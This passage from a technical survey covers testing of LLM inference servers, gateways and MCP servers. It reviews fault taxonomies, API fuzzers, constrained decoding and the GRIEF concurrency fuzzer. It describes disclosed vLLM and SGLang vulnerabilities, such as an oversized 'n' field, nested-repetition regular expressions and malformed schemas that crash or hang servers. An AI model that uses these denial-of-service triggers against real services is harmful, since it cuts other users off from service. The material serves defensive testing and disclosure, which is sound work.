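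*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that many silent errors go unreported. The tool it describes runs a suspect engine and a trusted reference on the same task, compares their intermediate results, and locates the component where they diverge. On 17 real silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, the tool's first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time, at about $30 per case. It also found four new bugs, which the developers confirmed.

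One confirmed bug report is enough to show that a kind of fault exists, and the discussion and fix usually reveal its mechanism. A tester can turn the report into a seed for a fuzzer or a fault to inject.

### Two taxonomies of faults in MCP software

In 2026, two groups published classifications of faults in MCP servers. For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) collected 473 repositories from two public directories, all with signs of active maintenance in September 2025. They picked the 200 with the most closed discussion threads about bugs. In a trial sample, 80% of the candidate threads had nothing to do with MCP, so they kept only threads that contained at least one of 31 MCP-related terms. Of the remaining 2,016 threads, 833 described a fault in a running server that affected its MCP functions. Those threads came from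 at most 177 repositories, so the often-quoted figure of 473 overstates the breadth of the evidence.

The faults were sorted into 11 categories and 27 subcategories, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.94. Three categories account for 58% of the threads. The largest covers declaring tools, running them and returning their results (192 threads). The other two cover data that does not match its declared format (147) and the handling of stored state and configuration (143).

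Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied 279 repositories that use the protocol's Python toolkit. They used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to separate bug reports from other closed issues. It matched the researchers' labels on about 77% of a 40-issue trial set, so this step probably lost some bugs. They then removed issues that developers had closed as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, which may have excluded some faults that depend on timing. They used a clustering program and a keyword search to narrow 3,282 bug reports to 407 about MCP, which two researchers labeled by hand.

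Of the 419 labels they assigned, 32% concerned the link between a server and its tools, 29% the link between a server and its host (the AI application that connects to it), and 27% the server's own setup. Documentation accounted for 7% and ordinary programming mistakes for 5%. The last figure is low partly because they had already excluded 2,875 bugs that were not about MCP.

The two groups agree that many faults occur where a server interacts with something else, such as a tool, a configuration file or the application that launched it. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because Owotogbe and colleagues left out build and environment problems, while Taraghi and colleagues counted 70 faults from missing dependencies and incompatible platforms. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than if their samples were separate, because both cite issues from some of the same projects, including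 Basic Memory and Zen MCP Server.

Both groups found servers that broke their own connections by printing log messages. A server that runs on the user's machine often sends its protocol messages through standard output, where programs normally print text. If the server also prints a log line there, the host tries to read that line as a protocol message and fails. Owotogbe and colleagues report this bug in a server from the software company CircleCI, and Taraghi and colleagues report it in a Wikipedia server. The Wikipedia server was unusable over standard output until its developer moved the log to another channel.

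In other cases the server failed but appeared to work. Basic Memory, which stores notes for AI assistants, returned an empty result for addresses that contained an underscore, although the notes existed. An empty result gives an assistant no sign of a fault. Owotogbe and colleagues also found tools that failed but returned well-formed success replies. Taraghi and colleagues report five cases in which a tool logged success for an operation that did not have its intended effect.

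Some replies were correct but unusable. A server for a tool named Graphiti attached a list of 1,536 numbers to every fact it returned, which inflated its replies from about 5,000 tokens to more than 250,000. A server for Jupyter notebooks returned source code as a list of single characters.

Several faults depended on timing or on what else the server was doing. One server raised an error when a request arrived before startup had finished. Zen MCP Server mixed up the sessions of two coding assistants, so a code review seemed to be about a different repository. In another project, a long-running job continued after its progress disappeared from the user's screen.

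There were also hindering failures. When a client requested a prompt that did not exist, FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, reported an internal error instead of "not found". In Apache APISIX, a gateway for web APIs, one logging plugin was set not to record response bodies, while a second plugin was set to record them. Because the two shared some code, the second setting overrode the first without a warning, and the log contained text the operator had chosen to leave out. Fuzzers built for MCP servers can look for several of these faults directly.

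Both groups also surveyed developers, which gives a rough check on the issue counts. Of the 55 developers who answered Owotogbe and colleagues' survey, 73% had encountered faults in running tools and 67% had encountered faults in passing on the results. Taraghi and colleagues got 41 valid responses, and 67% of those who answered the question had encountered faults in the handling of tool responses, though that fault type accounts for only 18 of the study's 419 labels. Failed tool calls account for 63 labels, but a smaller share of developers, 53%, had encountered them. Across all 29 fault types, the rankings by issue count and by developer experience had a correlation of 0.59. Issue counts are therefore a rough guide to what developers encounter, but they can be far off for a particular fault.

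The surveys have weaknesses too. Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 people, and fewer than 5% responded. According to the abstract, the average respondent had met 20 of the 27 subcategories, but the average in the published table is 44%, or about 12 of 27. The discrepancy may be because the researchers asked about 45 provisional fault types, and 44% of 45 is about 20. Surveys also can't reveal faults that developers never noticed.

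### Loud and silent failures in gateways

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) sorts gateway failures by the layer in which they start and by whether ordinary monitoring would reveal them. A loud failure produces an error code, a crash, a timeout or some other signal that sets off an alarm. A silent failure returns wrong content with the success code 200 and passes every health check. The paper describes five cases, three of them from the issue tracker of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway.

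| Failure | Layer | Loud or silent | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation turns disappear | State and sessions | Silent | Their own stress tests |
| Two tool calls merge into one | Streaming | Silent | LiteLLM issue |
| A count of active requests never goes down | Governance and cost | Loud | LiteLLM issue |
| One slow call freezes the gateway | Network | Loud | LiteLLM issue |
| All clients retry at the same moment | Governance and cost | Loud | Their own stress tests |

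Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent ones. Five cases cannot establish how often any kind of failure occurs, and only two of the five are silent. Both work for Metriqual, a gateway company. Their stress tests were part of a benchmark for detecting lost conversational context, so they were well placed to find that fault. The cases are more convincing as examples, because Pandey and Singh accepted only failures whose mechanism they could explain and published scripts that reproduce three of them.

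The counter case shows how a small omission can shut out a customer. The gateway adds one to a shared count when a request starts and should subtract one when it ends, but the code skipped the subtraction on some provider errors. The excess grew by one with each such error until the count reached the limit and the gateway refused every request on that API key, even though none were running. An administrator had to reset the count by hand. The refusals are obvious, but the count can rise unnoticed for a long time before they start. A tester can find the bug earlier by making the provider fail repeatedly and checking that the count returns to zero.

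In the freezing case, one thread served all requests, so a single call that waited for an answer held up everyone else. Pandey and Singh give two versions of the cause, with different issue numbers: a health check that queries a database, and an image download from an address that never responds. In the retry case, a simulated provider failed briefly while 100 agents were using it. The agents all retried together after the same fixed interval, exceeding the provider's rate limit each time, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is for each client to wait longer after every failure and add a random delay.

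The disappearing turns come from what database engineers call a lost update. Suppose that a program stores a conversation of ten messages, and two requests for that conversation arrive close together:

1. Request A reads the ten messages and sends them to the model with a new question.
2. Request B reads the same ten messages and sends them with a different question.
3. A receives its answer and saves the conversation, which now has twelve messages.
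4. B receives its answer and saves its own version, which also has twelve messages. A's question and answer are gone.

Between reading and saving, the program waits for the model, which can take many seconds and gives a second request plenty of time to interfere. Every request succeeds, but the next time the user writes, the model receives an incomplete history and gives a fluent answer based on it. In the stress tests, many conversations also shared one store, and pieces of one conversation turned up in another. The system preserved context almost perfectly with 5 conversations at a time, but its score fell to about 28% with 100.

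Pandey and Singh fixed the problem by giving each conversation its own copy of the history. The fault was in their own test harness, so it shows that this design can fail, but not that any commercial gateway does. A tester can check for the fault by sending two overlapping requests to one conversation, each with a distinctive word, and then looking for both words in the stored history.

The merged tool calls involve a numbering error. A model can call several tools in one turn, and a streamed reply delivers the arguments in pieces. Each piece carries the index of its call so that the client can reassemble the arguments. In the reported case, Ollama, a program for running models locally, numbered the calls correctly, but LiteLLM computed its own index and restarted the count with every piece, so every piece had the index 0. A client that should have received one request to read `a.rs` and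 another to read `b.rs` joined them into `{"path": "a.rs"}{"path": "b.rs"}`, which is not valid JSON.

The client saved this text in the conversation history without an error. The error appeared only when the client sent the history back on the next turn, which led developers to look for a network problem. A tester who parses the arguments of every tool call would catch the fault on the first turn, but only with a prompt that makes the model call two tools at once, because 0 is the correct index for a single call.

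## Experiments with single requests to model APIs

The simplest experiment on a model API sends one request to an otherwise idle server and checks the reply. If the test fails, the tester knows exactly which input caused the failure and can send it again. This method cannot expose the faults that GRIEF is designed to find, because Zhao and colleagues explain that those faults depend on timing and shared state rather than on any single input. Most of the tools for single-request tests were built for testing ordinary web services.

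### From an API description to a test

Most web services are REST APIs, which other programs use by sending HTTP requests to addresses called endpoints. Many services publish an OpenAPI (formerly Swagger) document, a machine-readable description of each endpoint, the inputs it accepts and the replies it can return. These documents describe data in JSON Schema, a notation for the permitted structure of JSON. The OpenAPI Initiative (2025), which maintains the format, publishes the format's rules in JSON Schema too, so a program can check whether an OpenAPI document is well formed.

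Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts models, publishes an input schema for a chat endpoint. One field, `n`, sets how many alternative answers, or completions, the model writes for a prompt. The schema allows null or an integer from 1 to 128, with a default of 1. A fuzzer can use these rules to generate ordinary valid values such as 7, values at and just outside each limit (0, 1, 128 and 129), and values of the wrong type, such as 1.5 or a list. The schema also determines which of these values the server should accept, so it can serve as the test oracle.

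A fuzzer can also check each event in a streamed reply against a schema. According to OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events*, every event has an `object` field that always contains `chat.completion.chunk` and a `model` field that must contain text. These checks don't require interpreting the answer.

The method depends on how detailed the schema is. Cloudflare's schema describes `max_completion_tokens`, the limit on the length of the answer, only as an integer or null. A fuzzer that relies on this schema will treat −1 as a valid limit and report a fault when the server correctly refuses it.

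### RESTler, Schemathesis and EvoMaster

Some requests make sense only after others. On many model APIs, a client uploads a file, receives an identifier, and puts that identifier into a later request for a batch job. A fuzzer that made up identifiers would get little except "not found" errors. Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018), in *REST-ler*, described a fuzzer that works out such chains from the API description. RESTler, as most people now spell it, proceeds in rounds:

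1. It reads the description and notes which requests return an identifier and which ones need it.
2. It sends each request that needs no identifier, filling the open fields with values from short lists. For an integer, the list might be 0, 1 and −10, and for text, a sample word, an empty string and a very long string.
3. It keeps the requests that succeed and logs the errors.
4. It extends each surviving sequence with every request whose identifiers the sequence already provides, runs the longer sequences, and repeats until they reach a set length.

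By default, RESTler tries all combinations of the listed values. Ten open fields with three values each would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 requests, so for larger cases Atlidakis and colleagues suggest sampling the lists or covering every pair of values. Discarding sequences that the service rejects also keeps the search small. The original version counted only replies with status code 500 as bugs.

*Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) presents Schemathesis, which checks more of each reply. It uses property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that should hold for every input and a library searches for an input that breaks it. Schemathesis produces invalid requests by altering the schema to describe near misses, such as a value of the right type but outside its limits, and generating data from the altered schema. It then checks whether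 the service rejected the invalid request, whether the API description lists the returned status code, and whether the reply has the declared content type and fits its schema. When a check fails, the tool looks for the smallest input that still causes the failure.

Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo compared Schemathesis with seven other fuzzers on 16 open-source services, running each configuration 30 times. With all its checks on, Schemathesis reported 755 bugs. Only 111 were 500 errors, so a fuzzer with RESTler's original oracle would have missed the other 85% even if it had sent the same requests. However, 436 of the bugs were status codes missing from the API schema, and a developer could fix some of those by editing the schema. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo count them because they consider the schema as important as the code. That seems fair for a model API, whose users often write their clients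 from the schema alone.

EvoMaster, which dates from 2016, also has a white-box mode that records which statements and database commands the service executes, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). An evolutionary algorithm uses these records to choose which tests to develop further. But *Generating REST API Tests With Descriptive Names* (2025) notes that this mode works only for programs compiled for the Java virtual machine. vLLM and SGLang are largely written in Python, so a tester would have to use the black-box mode to test them.

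*Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (2026) reports on the use of that mode at Volkswagen, where the EvoMaster team was shocked by how few tests it produced. A fuzzer can make hundreds of thousands of calls in an hour, but EvoMaster saved a call as a test only if it returned a status code not yet seen from that endpoint. This would matter a lot for model APIs. A chat endpoint returns 200 both for a request for one completion and for a request with an elaborate schema, so the old rule would have kept only one of them. The team has since added finer criteria.

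*Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (Sahin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fuzzers in two rounds of experiments, and the comparison involves the developers of several of these tools. In 2025, each fuzzer had an hour on each of 36 APIs, without login details. In late 2026, each had ten minutes on each of 56 APIs, with login details. The later round included CATS, an open-source fuzzer from industry, and WuppieFuzz, which Rooijakkers, Nijsten and colleagues built on an existing library for coverage-guided fuzzing (*WuppieFuzz*, 2025).

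| Fuzzer | Endpoints that returned a success, 2025 | Lines of code run, 2025 | Endpoints that returned a success, late 2026 | Lines of code run, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoMaster | 47.4% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| RESTler | 23.6% | 27.6% | not included | not included |
| Schemathesis | 17.8% | 25.9% | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| CATS | not included | not included | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| WuppieFuzz | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.0% |

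Schemathesis overtook EvoMaster partly because its developers fixed a problem with request addresses after trial runs for the later round. Many API descriptions store the first part of every address in a separate field. In 2025, users had to supply that part to Schemathesis by hand, so it sent many requests to addresses that did not exist. The login details also helped, raising EvoMaster's average line coverage from 26.2% to 35.5% in a separate test on 15 APIs that require a login. The rankings are poor evidence about which search method is best, and Sahin and colleagues do not present them as such.

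The late-2026 round also shows that ordinary services often depart from their own descriptions. Schemathesis reported replies that did not fit the schema from 55 of the 56 APIs, and CATS reported that 52 accepted invalid input. These are the fuzzers' own reports, and some may be false alarms.

No published experiment appears to have run RESTler, Schemathesis or EvoMaster on a model API. The 56 APIs are Java or Kotlin programs, and none of the 16 services in the 2021 comparison runs a language model. However, vLLM's developers have adopted the approach. Kumar and Hill contributed tests that work from an OpenAPI 3.1 schema in *Add property-based testing for vLLM endpoints*, but their short note on the change gives no results. OpenAI also generates tests for its Python client library from an OpenAPI description. By default, these run against an address on the developer's own machine, so they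 test the client and not the service.

### Test values for a chat endpoint

Suppose a tester has a chat endpoint with Cloudflare's limits on `n` and a model with an 8,192-token context window. The caller can also supply a regular expression (a pattern that describes permitted text) or a JSON schema that the answer must fit. The table gives a small set of test values.

| Input | Test values | Valid response |
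|---|---|---|
| Number of completions | 1 and 128 | Exactly that many answers |
| | 0, 129, 1.5 and an integer far beyond any real use | An immediate error in the 400s that names `n` |
| Token limit | 1, and the exact room left in the context window | An answer no longer than the limit, marked as cut short if the limit ended it |
| | −1, and one token more than the room left | An error, or for the larger value a documented reduction |
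| Regular expression | A pattern for four digits | Four digits and nothing else |
| | A pattern with an unclosed bracket | An error that identifies the pattern |
| | A pattern with repetition nested inside repetition | An answer or an error within a fixed time, while the server goes on serving others |
| JSON schema | An object with one required number | A reply that passes a separate validator |
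| | An invented type name, or a minimum above the maximum | An error before the model runs |
| Unicode text | Emoji, Arabic, a null character | A normal answer, or a documented error for the null character |
| | Half of a two-part character | An error in the 400s or a documented replacement, but never a 500 |
| Truncated body | JSON that stops in the middle of a string | An error in the 400s |
| | Fewer bytes than the request's header announced | A timeout, after which the server closes the connection and frees the memory |

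A fuzzer could derive the values for `n` from the schema, but not the boundary for the token limit, because that depends on the prompt. If the prompt takes up 8,000 tokens, 192 remain, and the limits to test are 192 and 193. The tester has to count the tokens with the model's own tokenizer, including any the server adds around each message.

Two values can also be unreasonable together even when each is within its limit. For example, a request for 128 completions of up to 4,096 tokens each could generate up to 524,288 tokens. Other rules apply only at certain endpoints. vLLM's endpoint for batches of conversations accepts the same fields as its ordinary chat endpoint, but `n` must be 1 and the caller may not use streaming or tools. A tester should send `n` = 2 there and expect an error. If the server returns one answer per conversation instead, it has silently ignored the setting.

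The half character is worth testing separately because the error can occur long after parsing. Python's standard JSON parser accepts the escape code for half of a two-part character, and the failure comes later, when other code tries to convert the text to bytes. By then the request may have passed every check. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo list a similar bug that users found with Schemathesis, in which a library for login tokens caused an internal server error when the token was invalid Unicode.

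Testers should also add a field that the schema does not mention. In *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting*, a user on vLLM's forum reports that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit sent a tool definition with an extra field, `strict`. The server rejected the request because it did not permit extra inputs, and the error message gave this reason and the field's exact position. This met the standard for a valid rejection, but the user could not connect Semantic Kernel to vLLM, even though the field's value was only `false`.

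Response speed limits how many of these tests are practical. In the 2025 experiments by Sahin and colleagues, one fuzzer made up to 572,000 calls to an API in an hour. If a model takes a second per answer, a tester who sends one request at a time can make only 3,600. Testers can run more tests by using a very small model, setting the token limit to 1 wherever the length of the answer does not matter, and sending mostly invalid requests, which a good server refuses without running the model.

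When Sahin and colleagues reran tests that EvoMaster had generated, about 20% failed. Some had recorded a timestamp, and others relied on data that an earlier test had deleted. A saved test for a chat endpoint could similarly fail if it checked the exact wording of the answer, so it should check the status code, the fields and the number of completions instead.

### Missing checks in vLLM

OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a real fault caused by an oversized `n` (CVE-2026-34756). vLLM rejected any `n` below 1 but set no upper limit. The server copied the request once for each completion, in a loop on the single thread that handled all connections. With a large enough `n`, the server stopped responding to all requests, including the health checks that operators use to see whether it is running. Memory use then grew by gigabytes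 per second until the operating system killed the process.

All this happened before the request reached the queue for the graphics processor, so extra hardware would not have helped. The failure counts as catastrophic on the CRASH scale. vLLM had the fault from version 0.1.0 until version 0.19.0 added the missing limit in 2026. Its code declared `n` as a plain integer, so a schema taken from the code would have classed the huge value as valid. A fuzzer that only compared status codes with that schema would have missed the fault, but the old check for crashes and hangs would have caught it at once.

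Several other advisories concern regular expressions and schemas that callers supply. In May 2025, GCVE's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j* (2025) reported that an invalid regular expression crashed the vLLM server, as an invalid JSON schema had done before. The server should have validated the expression and returned any error to the caller. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2023* (2026) covers a related fault in versions 0.8.0 up to 0.9.0. A tool definition includes a schema for the tool's arguments, and vLLM did not check that schema's `type` and `pattern` fields before compiling them. A type name outside the six it supported, or a pattern with an unclosed bracket, crashed the worker process that ran the model. All users of the server then got 500 errors until someone restarted the worker.

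A valid pattern can also do harm. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), vLLM compiled callers' regular expressions without a time limit, using one of several libraries, or backends. Patterns for the XGrammar backend were not checked first. For the Outlines backend, a check rejected certain constructs but did not estimate the pattern's complexity, so nested repetition passed and the number of states grew exponentially. One request could hang a worker indefinitely. Version 0.24.0 fixed both backends in July 2026.

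The fix did not cover a third backend, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) describes the same missing time limit in that backend, which version 0.26.0 corrected in August. A test that runs the same difficult pattern on every backend would have found all three problems at once. A new backend should also go through all the existing tests before anyone can select it, because new code will be handling the same inputs from callers.

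vLLM's own patterns were vulnerable too. CIRCL's *GHSA-vfm7-4h43-gp6m* (2026) lists regular expressions in a tool-call parser, the chat endpoint and one other file that became extremely slow on text with nested or repeated structures. This affected versions from 0.6.3 until 0.9.0. No field in an API description would lead a fuzzer to such a fault, since the harmful input is ordinary text. A tester can look for it by sending repetitive text of increasing length and plotting the time each request takes. If doubling the length far more than doubles the time even when the model generates a single token, the cause deserves investigation.

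### Structured output and constrained decoding

Servers compile these patterns and schemas to provide structured output, a feature that makes the model's reply fit a format the caller has chosen. An application that stores replies in a database, for example, may need an object with a name and an age. The usual technique is constrained decoding:

1. The server compiles the schema or pattern into a set of rules that track what may come next at each point in the text.
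2. Before the model's next token, the server works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking the rules.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens in the usual way, updates its position in the rules and returns to step 2.

If an age must be an integer, then after `{"age": ` the server permits digits, a minus sign and perhaps a space, but no letters. The server rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens without changing the model. If A is the set of permitted tokens, a token t in A that had probability p(t) now has probability p(t) / Σp(s), where the sum covers every token s in A.

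The compilation can take a lot of computation, so servers save the result. Miggo's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* reports that XGrammar, vLLM's default backend, kept compiled rules in memory, and that a stream of requests with different schemas could exhaust it. Exhausting memory this way takes many requests, but one is enough to check whether memory use returns to its earlier level.

To measure conformity, a tester sends many schemas and passes each reply to a validator. If an engine accepts 900 of 1,000 schemas and returns a valid reply for 855, it succeeds on 95% of the schemas it accepts but only 85.5% of the total. Both rates matter because an engine that refuses every difficult schema can score very well on the first. JSONSchemaBench, a benchmark from early 2025, made it possible to compare engines this way on about 10,000 schemas from real use. Real schemas are important because simple ones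 do not exercise the rarer features of the notation. When Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo tried Schemathesis on 66,925 endpoints from a public directory, it handled 97% of them. The most common obstacle was a schema that refers to itself, as a description of nested comments might.

The validator should not share code with the engine, and even a separate validator can be wrong. Fuzzing the Schemathesis generator exposed bugs in Python's widely used `jsonschema` library.

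An engine that ignores a schema keyword, such as a maximum, permits replies that break the schema, and a validator catches these only when the model happens to produce one. An engine with overly strict rules blocks legitimate replies, which a validator can't detect because every reply that gets through is valid. A tester can check for both faults without running a model. For each schema, the tester prepares some documents that fit and some that don't, splits them into tokens, and feeds them to the compiled rules one token at a time. The rules should permit every token of a fitting document and block each of the other documents at some point.

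Constrained decoding does not guarantee a complete reply either. It allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid document, but a reply that reaches the token limit stops there, often in the middle of an object. The server should mark such a reply as truncated. A test with a schema and a limit of five tokens shows whether the server does this and whether the client treats the fragment as a finished answer.

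A complete reply can fit the schema and still be wrong, and sometimes the constraint causes the error. Suppose a schema allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer to whether a contract permits early termination, and the contract does not mention the subject. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. The server removes "unknown", which raises "yes" to 60% and "no" to 40%. With greedy decoding the reply is always "yes", and it looks the same as a "yes" to which the model gave a high probability from the start. The software has done what the caller asked, so the fix is to add "unknown" to the schema.

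A tester can separate such cases from server faults by using a metamorphic relation. With greedy decoding, if the model's unconstrained answer already fits the schema, adding the constraint should leave the answer unchanged, because every token the model ranked highest was already permitted. A different answer suggests that the constraint is too strict, but the tester should first exclude harmless explanations. Some servers insert the schema into the prompt, some permit only one style of spacing, and rounding can still decide between two nearly tied tokens.

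## Experiments with many simultaneous requests to inference servers

A request that works on an idle server can fail when other requests run at the same time, even if all of them are valid. To reduce costs, inference servers run different users' requests on shared hardware and memory, so each user's answer depends on bookkeeping that also covers other users' requests.

Simultaneous requests start sharing resources when the server groups them into a batch. A scheduler decides which requests join the batch, which wait, and which must give up their memory when the server runs short. Requests in one batch may also need different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a base model for a task or customer. One server can keep several adapters alongside a single copy of the base model, but it must apply the right one to each request.

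Requests also share the KV cache. vLLM and SGLang reserve one large region of GPU memory for it and divide the region into blocks. Each request has a block table that lists the blocks holding its data. If two prompts begin with the same text, their tables can point to the same blocks for that text. This is called prefix sharing. The server counts how many requests are using each block.

Suppose request A uses blocks 0, 1 and 2, and request B, which begins with the same text, uses blocks 0, 1 and 3. When A's user disconnects, the server should free block 2 and keep blocks 0 and 1 for B. If it also frees block 1, it may give that block to a new request, C, which overwrites it. B then continues from a mixture of its own text and C's, and its user gets a fluent answer with a success code. The fault appears only if A ends while B is running and C arrives before B finishes, so a tester who sends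 one request at a time will never see it.

### How GRIEF searches for these faults

GRIEF, the greybox fuzzer that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, uses a whole timed trace of traffic as one test input. Each event in the trace is sending a request, cancelling one, disconnecting, or waiting. In a short trace made up only of valid requests, the fuzzer might send A, send B a few milliseconds later with the same opening text, cancel A, wait, and then send C.

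The fuzzer can mutate a trace by shifting its timing, so that A's cancellation arrives before, during or after B's first token. It can also add, remove or change events, for example by turning a cancellation into a disconnection. Finally, it can splice parts of two traces together, which may combine conditions that had never occurred at the same time.

GRIEF chooses which traces to develop further based on signals such as latency and, where the engine reports them, cache events such as a block being assigned or released. Code coverage would be a poor guide here because mostly the same code runs whether C arrives just before or just after A is cancelled.

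A suspicious result then has to pass through several stages:

1. After each trace, lightweight checks look for crashes, hangs, slowdowns, changed answers and inconsistent cache events.
2. If an answer has changed, GRIEF replays the request under controlled conditions and uses the log-probability rule to dismiss differences that rounding could explain.
3. If adapters are involved, it compares requests of matching type and length across adapters, to see whether one adapter's data has reached another adapter's request.
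4. If the anomaly is in the server's internal records, GRIEF runs the trace k more times and files a finding only if the anomaly recurs in at least two thirds of the runs, rounded up.

With three extra runs, for instance, the anomaly must recur at least twice. If the runs are independent, a fault that recurs in 90% of runs passes this test 97% of the time, while one that recurs in 30% of runs passes 22% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose a conservative rule so that developers would receive reports they could reproduce. As a result, GRIEF probably discards some real faults that need very precise timing.

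### What the campaigns found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang. Both servers ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on an H100 graphics processor. The abstract reports 15 vulnerabilities, but the rows of the results table add up to 13. Developers had confirmed ten, and two had identifiers in CVE, the main public catalogue of security flaws. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), a later University of Maryland article from July, reports 16 vulnerabilities and four CVE identifiers. The number confirmed is still ten in that article, so ten is the safest figure to quote.

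The campaigns show that valid traffic alone can expose faults in widely used engines within hours. They covered only sixteen hours of testing on two engines and one type of graphics processor, so they cannot establish how common such faults are, and Zhao and colleagues do not estimate how often they occur in production. Commercial services may run other engines, spread a model over many machines, or limit what one customer can send. Zhao and colleagues examined three of the findings in detail.

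### An answer that changed from 87 to 63

The experiment for the first case used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and school math problems with known answers. Each problem ran ten times under each of three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered a suspected fault in KV cache reuse. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The model answered 87 in all ten runs when the problem ran alone. Alongside the trigger request, it answered 63 in all ten because it left out the first 24. The server reported no error, and the wrong answer was as fluent as the correct one.

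Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to stale data in the cache. The ordinary neighbor had no such effect, which they take as evidence that batching alone was not responsible. They also replaced the trigger request's text with two unrelated texts, and the wrong answers remained bit-for-bit identical. They interpret this to mean that the trigger disturbs the server's state without passing its own content to the victim.

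GCVE (2026) lists the fault as CVE-2026-7141 and, since an update on August 25, marks its existence as disputed. An unnamed third party quoted in the record says the changed answers could come from rounding differences in ordinary batching, since requests that arrive at different times form batches of different shapes. The proposed patch also failed to fix the problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a May page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still recommends installing a patch and does not mention the dispute.

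The results are consistent with this objection. Xin and colleagues found that rounding can change the answer to a math problem. It can do so in ten runs out of ten, because the same schedule produces the same batch shapes every time. The ordinary neighbor may have produced a different batch shape from the trigger request. The identical wrong answers also fit this explanation, since batch shape depends on the number and length of the requests, not on their words. If the victim had been reading the trigger's cached text, a new text would probably have changed the answer.

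The published transcripts are consistent with either explanation. In the outfit problem, the first difference is that the model writes "24 multiplied by 2" instead of "24 times 2", the kind of near-tie where rounding can change the outcome. In another problem, the model reached the correct answer of 20 but kept checking itself until it ran out of space, and the grading program recorded its answer as 40 because it took the last number in the text. A third transcript is harder to attribute to rounding, because it opens with a wrong total of 3,200 trees before any reasoning and then works out the correct total of 1,240.

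Running the same schedule in vLLM's batch-invariant mode would help identify the cause. If the answer still changed, the order of additions could not be the reason. If it stopped changing, rounding would be the likelier cause, though switching modes could also hide a fault in the ordinary kernels. The experiment shows that one user's request can reliably change another user's answer, but not whether the server corrupted any data.

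Brachfeld also reports that GRIEF found cases in which one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. That would be a much more serious failure, and rounding could not cause it, but none of the three detailed case studies is an example.

### One client and eight victims

In the second case, eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server while a ninth repeated one valid but resource-intensive type of request. The ninth client waited for each reply before sending the next request.

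| Phase | Victims' requests that received a first token | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
| During 47 minutes of interference | 16 | 18.8 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

The median wait grew about 1,550-fold, which understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that got a first token. After those, the victims received nothing until the interference ended. A latency monitoring chart would have had no new data during that time, so testers should record the number of requests served as well as their speed.

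The graphics processor sat idle for part of the time here, although expensive requests often delay others by keeping it busy. Zhao and colleagues traced the operating system during a similar run and found that the expensive request added work on the server's central processor at every step. The operating system kept pausing the loop that drives the engine, and each pause delayed every user. Fair scheduling inside the engine cannot prevent these delays, because the scheduler does not run while the loop is paused.

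The small model that Zhao and colleagues used may have made the effect worse, although they argue that using a small model on fast hardware makes their results more convincing because the server was nowhere near its capacity. A small model finishes each step quickly, so any extra work on the central processor takes up a large share of the time. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this with a checking tool that adds such work to every step. On vLLM, the tool slowed a model with one billion parameters by a factor of up to 3.67, but one with 14 billion by at most 1.04 on the same prompts. An operator of a large model should repeat the starvation test before assuming that its victims would fare as badly.

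### A crash that needed four conditions

GRIEF found the third fault about two minutes into its run on SGLang, after fewer than 200 traces. The trace that triggered it contained 53 events and crashed a freshly started server within about ten seconds. It combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one of those adapters. SGLang handled each of these conditions on its own without trouble.

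Together they caused the scheduler's list of adapters in use to briefly stop matching the adapters in memory. The server then built a batch that exceeded its own limit on adapters. An assertion, a line of code that stops the program when an assumption is false, ended the process for all users. The assertion may have prevented something worse, because a server that kept running could have answered some requests with the wrong adapter.

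The server's log showed normal work and successful replies until the crash, so it would have given an engineer little help in diagnosing the problem. GRIEF's record of the trace, with the timing of each event, made it possible to reproduce the crash.

Public advisories describe other vLLM faults that depend on how requests overlap. One involves speculative decoding, in which a fast method predicts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, a certain mix of generation and cancellation requests could make the acceptance step produce a token outside the model's vocabulary. This crashed the worker process and cut off every client until someone restarted it.

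A check that works when inputs are tested one at a time can fail when they are processed simultaneously. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* describes such a failure in how vLLM handles prompts that arrive as numerical data, which it accepts only if an operator turns the option on. An earlier fix made vLLM check this data for validity by switching on a setting shared by the whole process, running the check, and then restoring the setting's previous value. vLLM processed the parts of a multi-part request at the same time, so one part could finish and restore the setting to "off" while another still relied on it, which let invalid data past the check. Version 0.26.0 fixed the problem. Regression tests for such a fix should run several valid and invalid inputs at once, since a test with one invalid input would have passed despite the bug.

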